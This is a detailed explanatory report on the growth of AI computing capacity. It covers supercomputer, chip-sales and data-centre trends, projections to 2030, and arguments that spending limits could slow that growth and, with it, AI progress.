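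Those early large systems were mostly scientific machines. Performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year among company-owned systems, compared with 1.9 among systems owned by governments and universities. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. For forecasts of commercial AI clusters, 2.7 is therefore probably a better starting point than 2.5.

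The study also links the growth of clusters to the growth of training runs. The number of operations in the largest runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. The performance of the leading company systems, at whichever precision made them fastest, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and training runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year, which multiplies to 4.2. Longer runs therefore supplied a meaningful part of the growth, but developers cannot keep extending them indefinitely, because a run that takes years would produce an outdated model.

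These estimates come from a dataset that held 10–20% of world capacity, including about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It had about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and few of Google's TPUs. Because the regression uses the ten largest systems, missing one of them distorts the result more than missing many small clusters, and companies are more likely than governments to keep a very large system secret. The narrow interval of 2.4 to 2.7 reflects only the scatter among known systems, not the uncertainty from missing ones. The cost figures are even less certain, with errors of up to a factor of three in either direction for 90% of systems. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless extended the trends to 2030, and other forecasters now commonly start from their projection.

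### Chip sales and the world stock since 2022

Sales data avoid the problem of hidden clusters because they cover nearly all chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The trend line is fitted to the number of H100 equivalents (H100e) sold each quarter, so the rate measures growth in quarterly additions, not in the total stock. Epoch AI nevertheless described it as growth in total available capacity, and other writers often quote it as growth of the world stock.

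Adding up the same quarterly estimates also gives the stock, shown in the first three rows below. The last row uses the total of 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 2025 growth rates that Epoch AI published later.

| Year | Sold in the year (H100e) | Growth on previous year | Total sold since the start of 2022 (H100e) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | – | 0.28 million | – |
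| 2023 | 1.3 million | 4.6 times | 1.6 million | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 4.1 times | 6.9 million | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | about 13 million | 2.7 times | 20.2 million | about 3 times |

The totals leave out chips sold before 2022, so the true stock grew by less than 5.6 times in 2023. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes that year's growth look somewhat larger than it was. Epoch AI expected the missing earlier data for these companies to have little effect on its long-run growth rate, and the table behind the estimate supports this. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, total sales grew about 3.4 times a year with the three companies included and 3.2 times without them.

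By October 2026 there was enough data to separate 2023 from the years that followed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that quarterly sales had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 they had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has slowed, but most of the slowdown came at the end of 2023, which was an exceptional year.

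It is much less clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but its accounts up to July 2026 included no Rubin sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. That was double the previous quarter's capacity, and more than the capacity of all the chips sold worldwide in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that jump helped keep growth at 2.5 times a year.

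New chip generations matter so much because they can raise the total computing power sold even when the number of chips does not grow. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025. The computing power sold still rose 2.9-fold, an increase that a forecast based only on the number of Nvidia chips would have missed. It rose because Nvidia had largely replaced the H100 and H200 with the B200 and B300, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Chip factories still had to produce more silicon, because the newer chips are larger, with two pieces of silicon instead of one.

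### The largest single site

Since 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The series starts with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 passed it the next month with 100,000 and reached 200,000 in February 2025. After that, the record moved between New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, which held it in May 2026 with 760,000.

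The nine records were set in less than two years and rose in uneven steps. New Carlisle went from 470,000 H100e to 690,000 in a single update in March 2026, while the record a month earlier had beaten the previous one by only about 4%. With so few records, the estimated doubling time could easily have been six or eight months if one building had opened slightly earlier or later. Still, the trend has held since Epoch AI published it in June. Extending it to late November gives about 1.4 million H100e, close to the estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2.

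Power at the largest site has grown more slowly. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year.

### Why the rates differ

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers (16-bit) | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Installed Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
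| World chip sales per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| World chip sales per quarter | 2023 only | About 6 times | 5 months |
| World chip sales per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| World stock | 2025 only | 3 times | 8 months |
| Largest site, computing capacity | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Largest site, IT power | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |

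The widest gaps between the estimates come from their different start dates. Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, which raises any average that includes that year. One year of sixfold growth followed by a year and three quarters at 2.5 times a year averages about 3.4 times a year, close to the January estimate of 3.3. An earlier start date lowers the average again because it adds several years before the boom. In an older series that starts in 2019, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown only 2.3 times a year. For a forecast from 2026 onwards, the rate of 2.5 since 2024 is the better guide to chip sales, unless there is reason to expect another year like 2023.

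Growth in the stock also slows later than growth in additions. In 2025, companies added about 13 million H100e to a stock of about 7 million, so the stock roughly tripled. If additions grow 2.5 times again in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will grow by about 2.65 times, even though additions will have grown at the same rate since 2024. The stock's annual growth would settle at 2.5 times only after several more years at that rate. Treating the tripling in 2025 as the current trend therefore partly extrapolates the surge of 2023.

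The largest data centre's capacity can also grow faster than the world total, because owners have been concentrating more of their chips at single sites. When Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, it had a little under 3% of the computing capacity that companies had sold by the middle of that year. Colossus 2 has an estimated 4–5% of the world stock. The largest site's faster growth rate is therefore the relevant one for the size of training runs at a single site, but it would exaggerate the growth in the number of people or agents that AI companies can serve.

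A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world stock tripled, and that Anthropic's probably grew even faster. Neither company can outgrow the world stock indefinitely, because it would eventually need all the world's chips.

Changes in precision account for a smaller difference. For company-owned supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found growth of 2.7 times a year at 16 bits and 3.0 times at the best precision available on each chip. The V100, which dominated in 2019, ran fastest at 16 bits, whereas the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Spread over the six years of the study, that single doubling adds about 12% a year, which explains the gap between the two rates (2.7 × 1.12 ≈ 3.0). Developers benefited from the doubling because they learned to train with shorter numbers, but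 it happened only once. A forecaster who extends the 3.0 rate to 2030 assumes that developers will keep moving to shorter numbers at the same pace, although few bits remain to remove.

### Computing power per watt

The two series for the largest site give a quick estimate of how fast efficiency is improving:

growth in computing per watt = growth in computing ÷ growth in power = 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

Each year, a site with the same IT power can hold about 1.4 times as much computing capacity as the year before. This matters for forecasts because electricity takes years to arrange. If the power at the largest site stopped growing, its owner could still increase its capacity by about 40% a year by replacing old chips with new ones, though this would be expensive.

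Other estimates of growth in computing per watt are in the same range. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 1.34 times a year for 2019 to 2025, at 16 bits and including cooling. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity at about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and converts these to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Over the two years, computing capacity rose about 17-fold and power capacity 9.5-fold, so computing per watt improved by a little over 1.3 times a year. Among the chips Nvidia sold, computing per watt of rated chip power rose faster, by about 1.5-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, when Blackwell chips replaced most of the Hopper ones.

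These estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI often estimates how many chips a site has from its power, and it converted OpenAI's gigawatts to computing capacity in much the same way, so dividing computing by power partly returns the efficiency Epoch assumed. The best support for the estimates is the speed and power draw Nvidia publishes for its chips. All of the figures are for peak speed.

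### What FLOP/s leaves out

The AI series above all measure arithmetic or electricity. But inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, is often limited by how fast a chip can read from memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory.

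A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. A single H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading the parameters once per token takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the chip could finish in 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the chip would spend over 99% of its time waiting for memory, so doubling its FLOP/s would make almost no difference to that user.

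Operators avoid much of this by serving many users at once, so each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. But the chip must also store intermediate results for each conversation, and these take up more memory as the conversation gets longer. AI agents add to this memory use because they build up very long records as they work through long tasks in many steps. Large models also do not fit on one chip, so operators must spread them over several, which have to exchange data for every token.

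Chip memory has long improved more slowly than chip speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled every 4 years and the rate at which chips could read from memory doubled every 4.1 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. From that history alone, one would expect growth in FLOP/s to overstate growth in the capacity to serve users.

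Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure inference capacity more directly. The Index compares chips by their performance at inference, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It can replace H100e as the weight for each chip in the sales data. Two chips with the same 8-bit speed count equally in H100e, but the one with better memory or faster links can count for more in the Index.

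Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the Index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of AI agents, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity at 8 bits grew 2.6 times. This is the opposite of what the memory wall would suggest. Each unit of 8-bit computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Bogaart and colleagues say they created the Index because inference can improve far more than raw speed suggests.

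The design of recent systems probably explains part of the difference. A typical H100 server closely links eight GPUs, while a GB200 or GB300 rack links 72. An operator can spread a large model across the whole rack, so each GPU holds a smaller share of the parameters and has more memory left for conversations. Such a large jump may not happen every year, and one year of data is too little to tell whether inference capacity will keep growing faster than FLOP/s. The 4.6 figure is also specific to agents. Short conversations need less memory, so the gain for them could well be smaller.

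Even fast growth in inference capacity may not meet demand. In May 2026, six months before the Index came out, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated the trend in world inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

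## The case that growth continues to 2030

Forecasters who expect capacity to keep growing at its recent rate until 2030 argue that developers have a strong reason to keep buying computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Researchers have also examined each obstacle, from electricity to chip factories, and found that the trend could continue until about the end of the decade.

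Forecasters project capacity in two ways. One is to fit a growth rate to past data and extend it. This works for any date but assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. The other is to add up the sites that companies are already building, which gives firmer numbers but only for the next two or three years.

### Extending the trend

The best-known trend projection is the one by Pilz and colleagues. They started with Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, and multiplied each of its figures by the growth rate from their regressions, once for each year:

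value in June 2030 = value in March 2025 × (growth per year)^5

Performance would reach 1.98 × 10^20 × 2.5^5, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A single system would then match 20 million H100s, roughly as much computing as companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Date | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100s with the same speed | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
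| March 2025 (Colossus) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

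Pilz and colleagues call their method simplistic and round the results heavily. They apply five yearly steps of growth to a period of five and a quarter years. Compounding over the whole period would give 2.4 × 10^22. Using the growth rate for company-owned systems, 2.7 times a year instead of 2.5, would give about 3.6 × 10^22 over the same period.

They then considered whether anyone could build such a machine. They estimated that factories would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, starting from 2 to 4.5 million a year and multiplying output by 1.3 to 2 each year. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of the 2030 total. Spending $200 billion on hardware and about $90 billion on buildings also looked possible, since Amazon alone had announced more than $100 billion of spending for 2025.

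They were more worried about electricity. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial facility that used even several gigawatts. They thought 2 GW in 2028 was likely feasible but expected power to become the main constraint after that. Companies might then spread a training run over several sites, in which case the largest single system could fall behind the trend while the company's total capacity kept up.

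The projection also leaves out the length of training runs. If runs kept getting longer at their past rate, the largest would last 16 months by 2030, which is probably too long to be worthwhile. If they stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow more than 2.5-fold a year to keep training compute on its past trend.

### Adding up the sites under construction

Epoch AI's site database can be used to check projections for the next few years. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. The table lists ten of the largest sites due by the end of 2028.

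| Site | Chip owner | Projected capacity (H100e) | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Possibly Meta | 2.25 million | November 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 4.53 million | May 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 5.10 million | December 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2.84 million | December 2028 |
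| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | 4.2 million | Late 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | 2.9 million | Late 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Oracle | 2.6 million | Late 2028 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank | 2.5 million | Late 2028 |

The figures for New Mexico, Fairwater, Hyperion and Milam come from separate site pages that Epoch AI updated between July and November 2026. The figures for the other US Stargate sites come from Epoch AI's April survey of the project, and the dates in the first three rows come from a June list.

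These dates are estimates, and the reasoning differs by site. A permit for the New Mexico site lists December 2027 as the end of stormwater work, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year because the site was still at an early stage in June. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes construction will take two years from May 2026, when crews were grading the land for nine more buildings. At Hyperion, the buildings should be ready before the electricity is, so Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2.84 million H100e once two gas plants are finished, which the local utility expects by the end of 2028, and the full 5.24 million once another plant follows in 2029.

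The capacities also depend on chips that are not yet in use. New Mexico's 5.10 million H100e would draw 1,750 MW of IT power, or about 340 watts each, compared with about 810 at Abilene today. With Abilene's chips, the same power would support only 2.2 million H100e. For sites like this, Epoch AI starts from the planned power and assumes that chips will keep improving in efficiency at their past rate, so adding up sites is also partly a trend projection.

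The newest figures support some trends better than others. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected the capacity of the largest site to return to its trend of growing 3.3-fold a year, when Cedar Rapids opened with 3.5 million H100e and Hyperion with 3.7 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that it cut its estimate for Cedar Rapids in October, after replacing many of the Rubin chips it had assumed with older B300s. Hyperion is now expected to be smaller and to open about a year later than forecast in June.

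If the current list is right, the record will rise from 1.475 million H100e in late November 2026 to 5.10 million at the end of 2028, or 1.8 times a year. Growth of 3.3 times a year would require about 18 million by then. The list does fit the slower projection by Pilz and colleagues, because today's record is ahead of their path. Fairwater would have 4.5 million H100e in May 2028, against their projection of 3 million for June, and New Mexico would be roughly on their path at the end of 2028. Hyperion, with 5.24 million at the end of 2029, would be well below it.

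The list is much weaker evidence about world capacity. The ten sites add up to about 31 million H100e, roughly what the world had running in late 2026. But if chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, companies will have bought about 340 million H100e by the end of 2028, so these ten sites would hold less than a tenth of the total. The rest would have to go into smaller sites, sites nobody has spotted, or sites that builders haven't started.

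### Four limits on the largest training run

A trend can also fail because some input runs out. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined that possibility in 2024, in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The number of operations in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. They estimated how large a run the supplies of power, chips and data would each allow, and how large a run could finish in time.

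They began the power estimate with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

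27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

They thought a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. They also considered a training run spread over many sites. They estimated that American data centres of all kinds would have 90 GW by then and that ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the most power had a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 GW into one run. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

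For chips, they expected the bottlenecks to be advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. Based on suppliers' plans, they projected that AI processor output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. After dividing the stock among competing companies and setting some aside to serve users, they estimated that about 100 million H100e would be available for a single training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need almost 20 million.

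Data is a limit because developers get the best results by increasing model size and training data together. The web held about 30 times as much text as the largest known training sets. Training a model 30 times larger on all of it would take 900 times as many operations, or about 8 × 10^28. That falls short of the target, but images and video could roughly triple the supply of data. The study left out AI-generated data, which could add much more.

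The remaining limit is time. Developers train a model on one batch of data after another, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order, with a short delay at every layer while chips exchange results. Larger batches reduce the number of batches needed, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. Only so many batches fit into a run of a few months, however many chips the developer has.

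| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The tightest of these limits determines how large a run can be. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030, so the fourfold trend could continue. Power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. This conclusion is about technical feasibility, and the study only briefly discussed whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

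Several of the inputs are now out of date, and most were too cautious. The low end of the range for a single campus in 2030 came from Amazon's 960 MW nuclear power contract, and two sites already have more IT power than that. The study put AI data centres in North America at 3 GW in 2023 and projected about ten times as much in the United States by 2030. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, already have 15.7 GW. Developers have already largely switched to 8-bit training, which the study projected would happen by 2030. The estimates of delay assumed servers with eight GPUs, and the study suggested larger servers as one remedy. Racks that link 72 GPUs have since become common.

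Chip output has also grown faster. The study estimated that the world would need close to 100 million H100e by 2030 for one company to have 20 million. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

### Forecasts of the world total

In his compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, Romeo Dean projected that the total capacity of the world's AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. This rate is the product of 1.35-fold annual growth in chip performance per unit area of silicon, in line with the past trend, and 1.65-fold annual growth in the total area produced.

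Dean derived the second rate from the same bottlenecks as the 2024 study. He expected packaging and HBM capacity each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Factories that make the silicon itself had plenty of spare capacity, so he did not expect them to limit production before 2028.

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Spending in the year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
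| 2025 | 18 million | $400 billion | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

In this forecast, the leading AI company's computing capacity grows 3.4 times a year, faster than the world total, because its share of the chips also rises. It would use around 10 GW by the end of 2027. That is in line with OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

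AI 2027 describes very fast AI progress, but Dean expected hardware growth to slow after 2027. He thought AI chips would start to use up the spare factory capacity, and that annual growth in chip production would fall from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. With the same gains in chip performance, the computing capacity produced each year would then grow by a factor of about 1.7. If production grew at that rate from the 60 million H100e he expected in 2027, the world stock would reach roughly 660 million by the end of 2030.

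AMD, a rival of Nvidia, projected much more at the CES trade show in January 2026. It estimated the world's AI computing capacity at about 100 zettaFLOP/s and expected more than 10 yottaFLOP/s within five years, a hundredfold increase, or 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is 40 zettaFLOP/s at dense 8-bit precision, so AMD probably counted lower-precision arithmetic or sparsity. AMD also sells AI chips and benefits if customers believe the forecast.

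Still, the growth rate matches that of recent chip sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 13 million H100e in 2025, the total will reach about 2.1 billion by the end of 2030, which is also a hundredfold increase. If chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, a hundredfold increase in computing takes nearly 19 times the power. The chips sold by late 2025 were rated at over 10 GW, so those sold by the end of 2030 would need more than 180 GW, not counting cooling. The United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023. Meeting this forecast would be far harder than building one 9 GW supercomputer, so evidence that a company can build the supercomputer does little to support the forecast.

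### Why growth might pay for itself

Pilz and colleagues explain the projected growth as a reinforcing cycle. In the early 2020s companies trained models that they could sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and their success attracted investment. They used the money to build larger clusters and train better models, which brought in more customers and more money. On this account, growth continues for as long as better models earn enough to help finance the next round of construction. AI 2027 makes the same assumption, with the leading company's revenue and costs both roughly tripling each year.

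If a cluster earns a lot of money, its owner can also afford to pay heavily for whatever is scarce. Epoch AI calculated that building and running a gas plant to power an H100, which cost about $30,000, would add at most about $6,000, or 20%. By 2030 the share would rise to about 40%, because the price of computing falls faster than the power it needs. Even then, a company that could afford the chips could probably afford the power plant. Spending more does less to shorten delays, such as the roughly ten years that new transmission lines typically take in the United States.

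### If the causes do not last

The main weakness of extending a trend is that a fitted line doesn't account for what caused the growth. The leading system's hardware cost rose from $200 million in 2019 to $7 billion in 2025 because companies and investors decided that AI was worth it. Reaching $200 billion would take another increase of almost 30 times, and the regression can't show whether customers will pay enough to justify it. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all the trends ultimately depend on AI applications producing enough economic value.

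Those who expect growth to continue can argue that companies are already committed for the next two to three years, and that pulling out now would mean abandoning half-built sites and breaking long contracts. OpenAI has pledged to buy $300 billion of infrastructure from Oracle, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers*. Oracle will lease the New Mexico site for 18 years, according to Cleanview, which tracks such projects. In April 2026 Epoch AI found active development at all seven of Stargate's American sites, with over 9 GW planned by 2029, and called the project "more than pure ambition". Satellite images from September show three complete buildings at Hyperion and work on five more.

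This is a good reply for the largest sites up to the end of 2028, though Epoch AI warns that plans can change after building begins. It is weaker for the world total, because the known sites account for so little of what the trend requires. The list has almost nothing for 2029 and 2030 except the last part of Hyperion, but this is not evidence of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so builders could start a site in 2028 and have it running by mid-2030.

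## The case that spending limits will slow growth

How much computing companies buy depends on how much they spend and on how much computing each dollar buys:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

Computing power per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. At a rate of 1.37, companies would have to spend about 1.8 times as much each year to keep the total computing power of chips sold growing 2.5-fold annually. Forecasters who expect a slowdown accept that chips will keep improving, but doubt that spending can keep nearly doubling. They argue that within a few years the bill would be too large for technology companies and their lenders, and large even relative to the US economy.

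### What continued growth would cost

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is typically $30 billion. Epoch AI applies the same price to every site and year because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Its earlier estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The Information reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given a figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

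At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 9 GW supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would cost $270 billion, close to their own total of about $290 billion for hardware and buildings. If the cost of the largest site then doubled each year, it would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2033, three times the operating cash flow that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle will together generate in 2026.

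Total spending becomes implausible sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, and gives analysts' average forecasts for later years. The table compares those forecasts with two faster paths. The last column shows the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, scaled up from the first nine months of 2026 to a full year and then extended at its recent growth rate of 23% a year.

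| Year | Spending if it doubles each year | Spending needed for 2.5-fold growth in sales | Analysts' forecast | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $6.2 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

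US GDP is about $33 trillion a year, so three more doublings would bring spending to almost a fifth of it, though some of that money would go to other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that investment in computing infrastructure within the United States made up 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Three more doublings would make it 11%.

Epoch AI got the 1.4% figure by adding up spending on data-centre construction, networking equipment, and computers, counting only the computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend. That excess may include some ordinary office computing. Even if the true share were 1%, three doublings would take it to 8%.

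### How much growth would remain

Vladimir Nesov made the best-known version of this argument in May 2025. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compared the systems that developers used, or were about to use, for their largest training runs:

| Year | Training system | 16-bit FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
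| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs (Abilene) | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |

The speed of training systems rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year, while their cost rises 2.35 times a year. At that pace a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubted that anyone would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, spending would level off and computing would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4 times a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years.

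Commenters on the post thought this was somewhat too pessimistic. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. But the saving would come only once, and even a 60% cut would bring the second 2,000-fold gain forward by less than three years. Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side. If factories produced 1.3 times as much chip area each year and each unit of area became 1.2 times as fast, computing would grow by about 1.56 times a year, and the second gain would take 17 years. That growth rate is still much slower than 3.55 times a year, so the disagreement is mainly about how much growth would slow.

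For single sites, the slowdown may begin before Nesov's date. Stargate New Mexico has the most computing capacity of any known site due by the end of 2028. It would cost about $67 billion at Epoch AI's rate, less than half of Nesov's $140 billion. A developer could still spend $140 billion on one training system by linking several sites.

The world total would slow more gradually than the largest training systems because old chips keep working. Suppose chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, and spending then follows the analysts' forecast, rising to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying level. If computing per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year and companies spend the same share of their budgets on chips, the total sold would be:

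| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Spending levels off after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million H100e | 53 million H100e |
| 2027 | 130 million | 120 million |
| 2028 | 340 million | 200 million |
| 2029 | 850 million | 320 million |
| 2030 | 2.1 billion | 480 million |

On the slower path, the world would have less than a quarter as much computing capacity in 2030 as on the faster one. It would still have nine times as much as at the end of 2026, and the total would be growing by about 1.5 times a year. The two paths are hard to tell apart until 2028, so strong growth through 2027 would not show which path the world is on.

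The leading AI developers could delay their own slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If the two companies had 20% and quadrupled their computing capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world total. Fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

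### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a spending slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. An AI system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

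In their model, time horizon depends on the computing used for training and on the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing. Computing and time horizon had both grown at steady rates, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple rule:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in computing × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in computing)

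If computing grows half as fast, so does time horizon. (The growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from quadrupling each year to doubling each year counts as halving the rate.)

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had trained models of different sizes with the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with the computing used in training roughly as predicted, although the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call this evidence limited.

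The projection of future computing uses OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, in which growth continues at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because systems reach that milestone later and more of their progress therefore happens at the slower rate.

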